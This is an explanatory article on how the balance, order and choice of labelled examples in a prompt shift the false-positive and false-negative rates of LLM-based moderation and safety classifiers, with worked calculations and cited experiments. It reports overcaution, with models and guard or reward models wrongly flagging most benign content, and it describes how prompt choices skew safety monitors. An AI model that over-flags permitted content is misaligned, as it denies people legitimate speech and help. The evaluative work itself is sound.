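# How the examples in a prompt skew content moderation and safety classifiers

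## What is a prompt-based safety classifier, and how is its error measured?

A prompt-based safety classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, called a prompt, to sort text into violating and safe, without being trained for that particular task. An operator describes what to look for, often adds a few correctly labeled examples, puts the new item at the end, and takes the model's next word as the verdict. Online platforms can run these classifiers on users' posts, and companies that offer AI chatbots can use them to check both users' requests and the chatbot's answers. Much of their appeal is that operators don't have to buy training labels, which can also be slow to collect. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Meta, going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually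 takes several months.

Swapping or reordering the labelled items in the prompt, or changing how many carry each label, may cause the classifier to flag more harmless posts or miss more harmful ones, even though the rule stays the same. Judging how large these shifts are, and whether they matter, requires knowing what the classifier computes and how researchers count its mistakes.

Here is an invented prompt for a neighbourhood forum:

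> Decide whether the post breaks the forum's rule against threats and harassment. Answer with one word, "unsafe" or "safe".
>
> Post: I know which bus you take home. Watch your back.
> Label: unsafe
>
> Post: That referee needs glasses. What a joke of a match.
> Label: safe
>
> Post: Nobody here would miss you if you disappeared.
> Label: unsafe
>
> Post: My knees are killing me after that hike.
> Label: safe
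>
> Post: Park in my spot again and you'll regret it.
> Label:

The four labelled posts are the examples, which papers also call demonstrations or shots. A prompt with examples is a few-shot prompt, and one with only the instruction and the new post is a zero-shot prompt. Researchers call the few-shot method in-context learning. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) stress in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* that this method does not change the model's parameters. The four posts therefore affect the model only while they are in the prompt.

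### From label words to a verdict

A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the forum prompt only two of them matter, "unsafe" and "safe", the label words. The usual calculation, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out, ignores all other tokens and rescales the two that remain so that they add up to one:

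$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Here *z* is the model's raw score for a label word. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 42%, "safe" 28%, and other tokens the remaining 30%. Then p(unsafe) is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28), or 0.60.

A threshold turns that number into a verdict. The forum would flag the parking post at a threshold of 0.5 but let it through at 0.7. Liu and colleagues at Meta set theirs on validation data, labelled items held back for this, so that the classifier meets a target for its errors or their consequences. A threshold need not be near the middle of the scale. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for Bangla-language chatbots, uses 0.43 to balance missed harm against false alarms and offers 0.35 for operators who want to miss less. Its classifier is a small statistical model with no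 prompt, but the threshold works in the same way. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, both correct and incorrect. A classifier's operating point is its pair of error rates at a given threshold.

Moving the threshold changes little when a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning usually contains the answer already, so the probability of the label word is close to 0 or 1. The Meta team reduced this effect by sampling several lines of reasoning for each item and averaging the results, with little further gain beyond four samples.

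Often the operator can't see the probabilities. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) checked which commercial interfaces return them. Anthropic's Claude models never have, and Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens, compared with twenty for GPT-4o. An operator who receives only "safe" or "unsafe" has a single operating point and cannot adjust the threshold.

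*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes two substitutes that need only text: asking the model to state its confidence, typically from 0 to 100, or asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often each label comes back. Stated confidence refers to whichever label the model chose, so "safe, 95% sure" must be converted to a 5% probability of a violation. Even after conversion, the scores are coarse. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on three question-answering and inference benchmarks and found that stated confidence gave operators a median of six distinct cutoffs between automatic decisions and human review. Asking for three decimals made the ranking of cases worse in all six model-benchmark pairs they tried. Repeated sampling is similarly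 limited, since ten answers allow only eleven possible scores and cost ten times as much as one.

### What the classifier judges, and which kind of model does it

Moderating users' posts is the oldest of these jobs. People write the text, the platform sets the rules, and most of the posts are harmless. Prompt classification means screening the prompts people send to an AI system for requests it should refuse. Response classification means screening the system's replies for harmful content.

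Judging a request and judging the answer to it are different tasks. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared classifiers that saw only the prompt with classifiers that also saw the reply, and almost all of the best one's performance came from the reply. A harmful request may be refused, in which case the exchange causes no harm. But a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous procedure counts as unsafe under the labelling rules of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a classifier for replies. That classifier also scores the reply at every token, so it needs a rule for how many high scores in a row trigger a flag. Interpreting a false-alarm rate therefore requires knowing which of these tasks the classifier was doing.

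The model behind the prompt can be a general one that also writes emails and code, or a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to judge safety. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early guard model, is a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on labelled prompts and replies. Some guard models can also apply categories or policies supplied in the prompt, as general models do. Llama Guard accepts few-shot prompts with categories other than its own, and the models in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) label content under whatever policy the operator writes into the prompt. Guard models are not always more accurate than general ones. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama Guard model did worse than its own base model on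 posts from the social network Bluesky.

### Counting the errors

Every measure of error used below comes from one table of counts, which compares the classifier's verdicts with labels that people have assigned.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Violating item | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Safe item | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

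- The false-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe items that the classifier wrongly flags.
- The false-negative rate is FN / (FN + TP), the share of violating items that it misses.
- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of violating items that it catches, and so one minus the false-negative rate.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.
- F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro F1 calculates it twice, once with violating items as the class to find and once with safe ones, and takes the plain average.

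Unlike the two error rates, precision depends on prevalence, the share of violating items in the content being classified. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 posts violate the rules, which makes 300 violating posts and 9,700 safe ones. That share is realistic for a public platform, since Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of randomly drawn Bluesky posts unsafe. The table shows the results of three invented classifiers on these posts.

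| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Violating posts caught | 240 | 240 | 150 |
| Violating posts missed | 60 | 60 | 150 |
| Safe posts wrongly flagged | 485 | 970 | 194 |
| Precision | 33% | 20% | 44% |
| F1 for violating posts | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

A and B catch the same 240 violations and differ only in their false-positive rates. B's rate is five points higher, which adds 485 wrong flags, more than all the violations in the sample. This lowers the share of flags that are correct from one in three with A to one in five with B. When violations are this rare, a small increase in the false-positive rate inevitably adds many wrong flags, because that rate applies to 9,700 posts, while recall applies to only 300.

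Test sets often hide the problem. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026), a study of few-shot prompts that detect adverts for drugs, gambling and other illicit trade, uses two-class data with 2,800 illicit and 2,800 benign items. Classifier A would reach a precision of 94% on an evenly split set like that, with no change except in the share of items that are violations.

Many papers report precision and recall but no false-positive rate. One can recover it if the prevalence of the test set is known. Write *R* for recall, *P* for precision and *π* for prevalence. Out of *N* items the classifier catches *RπN* violations. If a share *P* of its flags is right, the wrong flags number *RπN*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Dividing by the (1 − *π*)*N* safe items gives

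$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{R\,\pi\,(1-P)}{P\,(1-\pi)}$$

Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, prompted several models to find criminally relevant insults and defamation in 3,263 German tweets, of which about 13% qualified. In their best configurations, Gemma-4 26B and EuroLLM 22B both had a recall of 0.740, but their precision was 0.445 and 0.180 respectively. By the formula, Gemma wrongly flags about 14% of the harmless tweets and EuroLLM about 50%. A platform would want to know these rates, but the published scores do not show them directly.

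The error counts also depend on how a study treats answers that contain no verdict. Gnadt and colleagues left them out, which hardly affected their results because fewer than 1% of the outputs were of this kind. Wu and colleagues dropped a small Gemma model after it failed to produce the set labels in up to 58.94% of cases. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), another study of Bluesky posts, counted a block by the model provider's own content filter as a "yes". That choice is defensible, but it means that when the filter blocks a harmless post, the block counts as a false positive for the classifier.

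### What a single score hides

Classifiers A and C have the same F1 for violating posts and the same macro F1, to two decimals. But C misses 150 violations, compared with 60 for A, and wrongly flags 291 fewer harmless posts than A does. If changing the prompt's examples turned A into C, a paper that reported only F1 would show no effect.

This happens with real systems too. In the moderation test of *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), two prompt settings have the same balanced accuracy, 94.7%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of safe items let through. The first setting misses 4.3% of risky items and wrongly flags 6.4% of safe ones, while the second misses 5.3% and wrongly flags 5.2%. People would disagree about whether to choose the second setting, which among the 10,000 posts above would miss 3 more violations but wrongly flag about 116 fewer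 posts.

The differences between models are far larger. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as moderators, found that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of benign content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. A classifier with high precision can still miss most violations. On the random posts that Majumdar and colleagues labelled, Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, meaning that it flagged nothing wrongly but missed about 88% of violations.

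The two kinds of error harm different people. A false positive harms the person whose post is removed or whose harmless question to a chatbot is refused. It can also harm businesses. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the example of advertisers who lose the chance to place ads because a cautious classifier excludes benign content. If people check every flag before anything happens, much of the burden shifts to the reviewers, who with classifier B would open 970 harmless posts to find 240 bad ones. A false negative harms the target of the threat, others who see it, or whoever suffers from what a chatbot helped someone do. Human review protects these people less, because a post that the classifier lets through may never reach a reviewer. Gnadt and colleagues, whose models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant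 tweets, consider the models fit to sort cases for human reviewers but not to moderate alone.

An operator who writes a few-shot prompt affects how these harms are divided, usually without meaning to, through three features of the examples. Class balance is the share of violating and safe items, which is two of each in the forum prompt. Order is the sequence of the examples. The forum prompt happens to end with a safe one, directly before the new post. The third feature is which items the operator chooses. The line about sore knees is included because it contains "killing" but threatens nobody. Replacing it with a post about the weather would leave the balance and order unchanged.

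## Why do the labels in a prompt change the verdict on a new item?

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration, using film reviews, that the labels in a prompt can change the verdict on a new item. The researchers gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 four sentences from reviews, each labelled Positive or Negative, and had it label new ones. They tried every possible order of ten sets of four examples. Reordering alone could take accuracy from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. Longer prompts did not reliably help, since accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples, and larger versions of GPT-3 could be unstable too.

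### Three biases

Under a bad prompt GPT-3 gave one of the labels far too often. Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases.

Majority-label bias is the tendency to predict the most frequent label among the examples. The test sentences were half positive and half negative, so predicting the majority label more than half the time meant making errors. In the extreme case of a prompt with one example, GPT-3 often repeated that example's label. On a task with 14 topics, adding one example to a zero-shot prompt cut average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

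Recency bias is the tendency to predict the label of the examples nearest the end of the prompt. Two positive examples followed by two negative ones biased GPT-3 strongly towards Negative. Three positive examples followed by one negative produced nearly 90% negative predictions, so here the last position outweighed the majority. The forum prompt in the previous section ends with a safe post, and a model with this bias would lean towards labelling the next post safe.

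Common-token bias is a language model's tendency to output label words that were common in its training text, whatever the examples show. On the 14-topic task, where every topic was equally frequent, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". For this reason alone, a moderation prompt with the labels "yes" and "no" may give different results from one with the labels "unsafe" and "safe".

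Together, the three biases mostly shifted GPT-3's output probabilities in one direction. In one prompt that Zhao and colleagues plotted, the model gave too high a probability of Positive across the board, and the usual threshold of 0.5 let through many false positives. A threshold of 0.68 would have made the same outputs 94% accurate. The model could tell good reviews from bad ones, but the cutoff was in the wrong place. (The correction that Zhao and colleagues propose estimates this shift and removes it.)

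### Example labels as evidence of prevalence

A model trained to continue text tends to predict more of what came before. If seven of the eight posts in a list are labeled "safe", the ninth probably will be too. Researchers often describe this as Bayesian inference, which combines a prior expectation with new evidence to produce a probability. In this view, the labels in the prompt are evidence of how common each label is, and they set the prior for the new post.

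The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Let *L* be the number of times likelier the post's text is to come from a violating post than from a safe one, and let the prompt contain *v* violating and *s* safe examples. Then

$$\frac{p(\text{violating})}{p(\text{safe})} = L \times \frac{v}{s}$$

If a post's text favours "violating" by 3 to 1, a prompt with equal numbers of violating and safe examples leaves the odds at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. With one violating example and seven safe ones, the odds become 3 × 1/7, or 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags the post under the first prompt and lets it through under the second. The table gives the probability of a violation for four posts under three prompts.

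| What the text favours | 1 violating, 7 safe | 4 violating, 4 safe | 7 violating, 1 safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating, 99 to 1 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Violating, 3 to 1 | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Safe, 3 to 1 | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Safe, 99 to 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 7% |

Clear cases keep their verdict under all three prompts, while the verdict on borderline posts changes. The harm from a skewed prompt therefore depends on how many borderline posts a platform receives. The prompt adds the same amount to every post's log-odds, which is the kind of shift Zhao and colleagues saw. Their best threshold of 0.68 corresponds to odds of about 2.1 to 1, so the prompt and the model's own biases had roughly doubled the odds of Positive for every review.

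The 30% in the table is correct if one post in eight really breaks the rules. The probability is wrong when the share of violations in the prompt differs from the share in the actual content. On a platform where 3% of posts are violations, the correct probability for the same post is about 8% (odds of 3 × 3/97), but a prompt with equal numbers of violating and acceptable examples gives 75%. On this reading, a balanced prompt isn't neutral either, because it implies that half of all posts break the rules.

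*Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised model that learns from many prompts. The items of each class form a cloud of points around a centre, and every share of positive labels is equally likely across prompts. The best prediction then follows the formula above with one added to each count, so *v*/*s* becomes (*v* + 1)/(*s* + 1). One violating and seven safe examples give 2/8 instead of 1/7, and the 3-to-1 post comes out at 43% instead of 30%. With ten violating and seventy safe examples, it comes out at 32%. The same imbalance has more effect in a longer prompt because a few labels are weak evidence of how common violations are.

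He and colleagues also proved that as one class's share of the examples approaches zero, accuracy on that class approaches zero too, even if the prompt grows long enough to contain many examples of both classes. A model given a moderation prompt with almost entirely safe posts would therefore miss nearly all violations. They checked the direction of the effect on two real models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, using 50 film-review examples and raising the share of positive ones from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. As the share rose, accuracy increased on positive reviews and fell on negative ones.

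Coin flips allow a cleaner test because a flip has no text to interpret. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models often start with a biased expectation and then update it broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The flips in the prompt also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, which suggests that stating the true prevalence may not cancel the effect of skewed examples. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 flips, one at a time, and compared their predictions with the same add-one rule. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. The rule can therefore predict the direction of a skewed prompt's effect better than its size.

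### What the Bayesian reading does not explain

The formula contains only counts, so reordering the examples should change nothing, but doing so changed GPT-3's accuracy by up to 39 points. Any Bayesian learner that treats the examples as interchangeable draws from one source must give the same answer in every order. It must also have the martingale property, which means that if it generates more examples from its own predictions, its forecast should stay the same on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested language models for this property and found that they violated it, according to *AutoElicit* (2024).

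In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) apply the Bayesian idea one example at a time. They inserted a new example into a fixed prompt and measured how much the model's baseline probability for each label changed. The lower the probability the model had given the new example's label, the more the baseline shifted towards that label. Two prompts with the same class balance could therefore have different effects. An obvious threat labelled "unsafe" should shift the baseline less than a joke labelled "safe" that the model would have flagged.

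Tan and colleagues also found an anti-recency bias in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, meaning that their verdicts shifted away from the most recent labels. GPT-3's had shifted toward them. The direction of the order effect evidently depends on the model, so an operator can't assume that the last example makes a matching verdict more likely.

Models also depart from the add-one rule when every example in the prompt has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models (models without training to follow instructions) eight short labeled descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks" with the label "dog". When all eight were labeled "cat", accuracy on new dog descriptions fell to 12% or less in every model, compared with 51–86% for a balanced prompt. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, got 42% of dogs right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but none with eight "cat" labels.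 Under the add-one rule, that change only raises the prior odds of "cat" from 4:1 to 9:1.

Liu argues that models treat the labels in the prompt as the complete list of permitted answers. To test this, Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of meaningless words such as "foo" and "vex". These words carry no information about cats and dogs, so a Bayesian learner should ignore them, but the models put 42–67% of their probability on them and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models could still recognise a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correct answer was almost always readable in the middle layers, even with eight "cat" labels, but later layers overwrote it.

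These were simple tasks, and the effect may be weaker in the chat models that operators usually use. Using the chat format reduced the accuracy gap to 18 points in one instruction-tuned Llama model, but Liu found that the benefit varied between model families. An operator who shows a classifier only violating posts, perhaps because safe ones seem too obvious to include, risks making it answer "unsafe" to nearly everything.

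A model can even learn to predict the opposite of the most common label in its prompt. He and colleagues trained a small model only on prompts in which exactly half of the labels were positive. When they then showed it examples that were all labelled positive, it predicted negative, which brought the share of positive labels closer to half. They call this mean reversion and note that real language models may not learn from such regular data. Still, the result shows that the effect of example labels depends on the patterns in a model's training text, so more labels of one kind need not produce more verdicts of that kind.

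### Attention heads that favour late examples, and heads that cancel them

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how label information moves through the network from the examples to the verdict. They used the base versions of three models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt contained up to twelve short sentences from two classes, such as complaints and compliments, mostly with arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar". They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They disabled heads, or replaced a head's output with its output for a nearly identical prompt, and measured how much the preference for the correct label changed.

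The process they found in Qwen3-4B resembles looking something up in a table.

1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads attach to each label the class of the sentence before it. The label "bar" now carries the information that it followed a complaint.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, it works out that sentence's class.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety "reader" heads search for labels attached to sentences of the same class and copy them towards the output.

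The model thus builds its answer from the examples' labels. But some distinctions, such as whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, could not be read from the model's internal state, and no number of examples taught it to apply them. If the same holds for moderation, examples can't teach a classifier a distinction in the rules that the model doesn't already represent.

The order effect arises in the third step. The readers give more weight to later labels, and Gao and Gao's figures imply that the last position gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much weight as the first. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against the most recent label. The model favored whichever label came last when the brakes were disabled. With the brakes working, reordering twelve examples made no difference on average, but it still changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of more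 than 2.7 in half of the prompts.

Zhao and colleagues found recency bias, while Tan and colleagues found its opposite. Two opposing groups of heads could explain this, since one pushes the model towards recent labels and the other pushes it away. The net effect depends on which group is stronger, which may differ between models and can differ between prompts for the same model. With six examples, the second group tilted Qwen3-4B away from recent labels. With twelve, the two groups roughly cancelled out.

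The study provides less evidence about majority-label bias. Gao and Gao report that some other components in the last layers, which process each position separately, favour the most frequent label. But they used equal numbers of each label in their two-class prompts, so they did not measure how this bias grows as a prompt becomes unbalanced. They found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads identified in the base Qwen3-4B still accounted for most of the effect in its instruction-tuned version. They did not study larger models, long instructions or moderation.

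Labels like "safe" and "unsafe" have meanings of their own, and another of Gao and Gao's experiments tested how much such meanings matter. They labelled sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food", then swapped the two labels. In the three main models, the examples and the meanings of the words had about equal influence, so the swapped labels left the models nearly undecided. The examples had more influence in larger models, and at 8 billion parameters they clearly outweighed the meanings.

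### The lean before any example

Those associations can favour one verdict even when the prompt contains no examples. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025), in *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, gave four models zero-shot prompts and compared how often each one predicted "abusive" with how often that was the correct label. A score of +50% means the model predicted "abusive" 50% more often than it should have. The table shows the scores on four collections of English social media posts and comments.

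| | Average | Civil Comments | HASOC 2019 | HatEval | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-Chat 7B | +139% | +508% | +2% | +15% | +29% |
| GPT-3.5 | +21% | +86% | +7% | −16% | +5% |
| Flan-T5 XL | −24% | −32% | −24% | 0% | −38% |
| OPT-IML 1.3B | −12% | +112% | −60% | −52% | −47% |

On average, two models appear to flag too much and two too little, but the averages depend heavily on Civil Comments. The scores imply that only about 8% of the comments there were abusive, few enough for false positives to dominate the count. Low prevalence doesn't fully explain LLaMA 2-Chat's result, because its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 45% of the harmless comments there, compared with about 14% in HASOC. A model's tendency to flag too much or too little can therefore vary considerably with the kind of text.

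Zhang and colleagues also told the models how common each label was. Giving LLaMA 2-Chat the percentages reduced its average over-prediction from 139% to 82%. Stating in words which label was more frequent brought the average to −9%, but on OLID it overshot to −55%. The method did not work for Flan-T5 and OPT-IML. Some models evidently use information about prevalence, but only crudely.

Newer models also lean in both directions. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much and OLMo-2-7B flagged too little. GPT-5.4-mini was closer to OLMo, flagging 10% of benign items and missing 19% of harmful ones. Part of a model's lean can come from the answer format. The benchmark's prompt offers two options, (A) to flag and (B) not to. Swapping the letters reversed the lean in four of twelve combinations of model and dataset, all with OLMo-2-7B or Gemma-2-9B. Rewording the policy reversed it in only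 one.

### Does safety training cause over-flagging?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the models' verdicts differ because the models were fine-tuned differently. LLaMA 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 were fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and, in LLaMA's case, penalised unsafe ones. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML were fine-tuned on collections of tasks that included abuse datasets, in which most items are harmless. This explanation fits the average results, but the four models also differ in size, design and training text.

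Research on refusals suggests a possible mechanism. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training teaches a model to react to verbal cues found in harmful requests, so it also refuses harmless requests containing the same cues. A classifier that reacted to "killing" in the forum's post about sore knees would make the same kind of mistake. But Xue and colleagues studied only refusals, and labelling a post is a different task.

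Some of the models used in safety training are far too strict. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) tested one that scores answers for harm so that training can penalise the harmful ones. The model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also marked 422 of 466 safe ones as unsafe. A chatbot trained against such scores might well become overcautious, though the test did not check this in a trained chatbot. The result also comes from the developers of a competing scoring model, which had far fewer false positives after training on the same data, so the data does not make this over-flagging unavoidable.

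Guard models, which have the most specialised safety training, give conflicting results. Majumdar and colleagues found that one safety model flagged far too many harmless Bluesky posts and too few unsafe ones. Llama Guard produced fewer false positives when they replaced its built-in categories with Bluesky's policy, which suggests that a mismatch between the rules caused some of the over-flagging. In *Safety-Flag*, by contrast, all four guard models had lower false-positive rates than the general models' average of 33%, but two of them missed many harmful items (35% for Llama Guard 3 and 50% for ShieldGemma).

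None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training, so the 2026 evidence does not settle the question. But *Safety-Flag* shows that further training can largely remove a lean. Training Llama-3.1-8B to reason before it answers cut the share of benign items it wrongly flagged from 85% to 17%, but raised the share of harmful items it missed from 8% to 21%.

### When the examples meet the lean

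A model's lean toward one label is another factor in the odds formula. Suppose the lean multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by four, and the text of a post alone gives 3 to 1 odds that it is unsafe. With a balanced prompt, the odds become 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. With one violating and seven safe examples, the probability is 63%, so the classifier still flags the post. If the lean instead divides the odds by four, the same two prompts give 43% and 10%, and the classifier flags the post with neither. Without a lean, the two prompts would have produced different verdicts. The same change of examples can therefore affect one model's verdicts much more than another's.

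Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found this kind of one-sided effect outside moderation. They used Llama-3.1-8B to judge, "Yes" or "No", whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. The prompt included four examples, and they changed the share labelled "Yes" while keeping the answers being judged the same. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of 200 answers from one dataset and 63.5% of 200 from a second.

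| Examples in the prompt | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Three "Yes" examples raised acceptance by 17 to 31 points over the balanced sets, while three "No" examples did not lower it in the first dataset and left it within the range of the balanced sets in the second. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "Yes", so "Yes" examples add to that lean while "No" examples must first cancel it. This explanation is incomplete, because the judge accepted about as many answers as people did when the examples were balanced, and so showed no excess of "Yes" verdicts to cancel. Also, if the lean and the examples each simply multiplied the odds of a "Yes", three "No" examples would still lower acceptance.

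The evidence is also thin, because each skew was tested with only one set of examples. The set with three "Yes" labels had a different mix of question types as well, which may explain part of the jump. But in a separate test with a single example, acceptances were also higher when the example was labeled "Yes" rather than "No", by 5 and 7 points on the two datasets.

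## What happens to errors when the balance of violating and safe examples changes?

Gnadt and colleagues changed the balance of the examples in four models' prompts and kept the tweets to classify the same. The models had to find tweets that amount to insult or defamation under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code. The labels come from up to six yes-or-no questions about each tweet. A tweet counts as criminal only if it expresses an opinion that disparages a living person or an identifiable group, and is either an abusive insult or abusive criticism on a matter of no public interest. Factual claims don't count because a court would need outside evidence to judge them. If the questions leave the answer open, the tweet counts as not criminal.

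About 13% of the 3,263 tweets meet this standard, but many of the others are still rude. One tweet that reads "Krankes Pack!" ("sick scum!") is labeled "not criminal", while another that calls a named person a "red moron" is labeled "criminal". Data like this contains many of the borderline cases that a skewed prompt affects most.

Each prompt contained the six questions, eight labelled tweets and the new tweet, and the model had to answer "True" or "False" without reasoning first. For every new tweet, the software picked the most similar labelled tweets from each class. Balanced prompts had four criminal and four non-criminal examples. Proportional prompts matched the mix in the data, which meant one criminal and seven non-criminal examples. Gnadt and colleagues ran each version with three orderings of the examples, and the results below are averages of the three. The rows marked "none"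 show results for the same instructions without examples.

| Model | Examples | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | none | 0.353 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 21% | 24% |
| | balanced | 0.436 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 14% | 28% |
| | proportional | 0.486 | 0.614 | 0.732 | 10% | 39% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | none | 0.174 | 0.892 | 0.420 | 63% | 11% |
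| | balanced | 0.245 | 0.802 | 0.571 | 37% | 20% |
| | proportional | 0.397 | 0.520 | 0.677 | 12% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | none | 0.500 | 0.113 | 0.558 | 2% | 89% |
| | balanced | 0.329 | 0.681 | 0.630 | 21% | 32% |
| | proportional | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.641 | 4% | 68% |
| EuroLLM 22B | none | 0.135 | 0.964 | 0.211 | 92% | 4% |
| | balanced | 0.188 | 0.854 | 0.451 | 55% | 15% |
| | proportional | 0.451 | 0.430 | 0.657 | 8% | 57% |

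Gnadt and colleagues report the precision, recall and macro F1. The two error rates are approximate, calculated from those figures by assuming a prevalence of exactly 13% and treating the average over three orderings as a single run. The false-positive rates could therefore be off by one or two percentage points, and by more for Qwen, whose results varied most with the order.

In all four models, proportional examples led to fewer false positives and more false negatives than balanced ones. EuroLLM's false-positive rate fell from about 55% to 8%, while its false-negative rate rose from 15% to 57%. For Gemma-4 26B, the best of the four, the false-positive rate fell only from about 14% to 10%, and the false-negative rate rose from 28% to 39%.

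Without examples, EuroLLM flagged nearly everything and Qwen almost nothing. Balanced examples moved both towards the middle, but EuroLLM still wrongly flagged more than twice as large a share of the non-criminal tweets as Qwen did. This fits the idea that example labels add to a model's existing lean. Qwen's results also show that examples can do more than shift that lean. With proportional examples, it caught 32% of the criminal tweets, up from 11% with no examples, and wrongly flagged only slightly more tweets.

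### Why F1 and recall favour different prompts

Macro F1 is higher with proportional examples in every model, and recall is higher with balanced ones. F1 counts a wrong flag and a miss equally, but the data contains almost seven non-criminal tweets for every criminal one, so a change in the false-positive rate affects F1 more than an equal change in the miss rate. Per 1,000 tweets, switching EuroLLM from balanced to proportional examples removes about 410 wrong flags and adds about 55 misses.

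Much of the gain in macro F1 also comes from the F1 for non-criminal tweets, which makes up half of the score. Calculated from the averages in the table, Gemma-4 26B's F1 for criminal tweets alone is 0.54 with either kind of prompt. Qwen's falls from about 0.44 to 0.39 with proportional examples, even though its macro F1 rises. Only Gemma-4 E4B and EuroLLM improve on both measures. An operator who chose Qwen's prompt by macro F1 would pick the proportional one, which misses more than two thirds of the criminal tweets.

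Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, a study of online hate speech, avoids this problem by treating precision and recall as the main results and publishing the full error counts for every configuration. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, measure over-flagging as recall minus precision, which is positive whenever a classifier flags more items than there are violations. With balanced examples, this difference is positive for all four of Gnadt and colleagues' models, ranging from 0.28 for Gemma-4 26B to 0.67 for EuroLLM. With proportional examples, it stays positive for the two Gemma models, drops to about zero for EuroLLM and becomes negative for Qwen, which then flags fewer tweets than there are violations.

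### Triage or automatic removal

Gnadt and colleagues argue for balanced examples because they see these models as triage tools, where reviewers check the flags but may never see what the model misses. The choice also depends on whether the extra flags are worth reviewers' time, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but saves no work.

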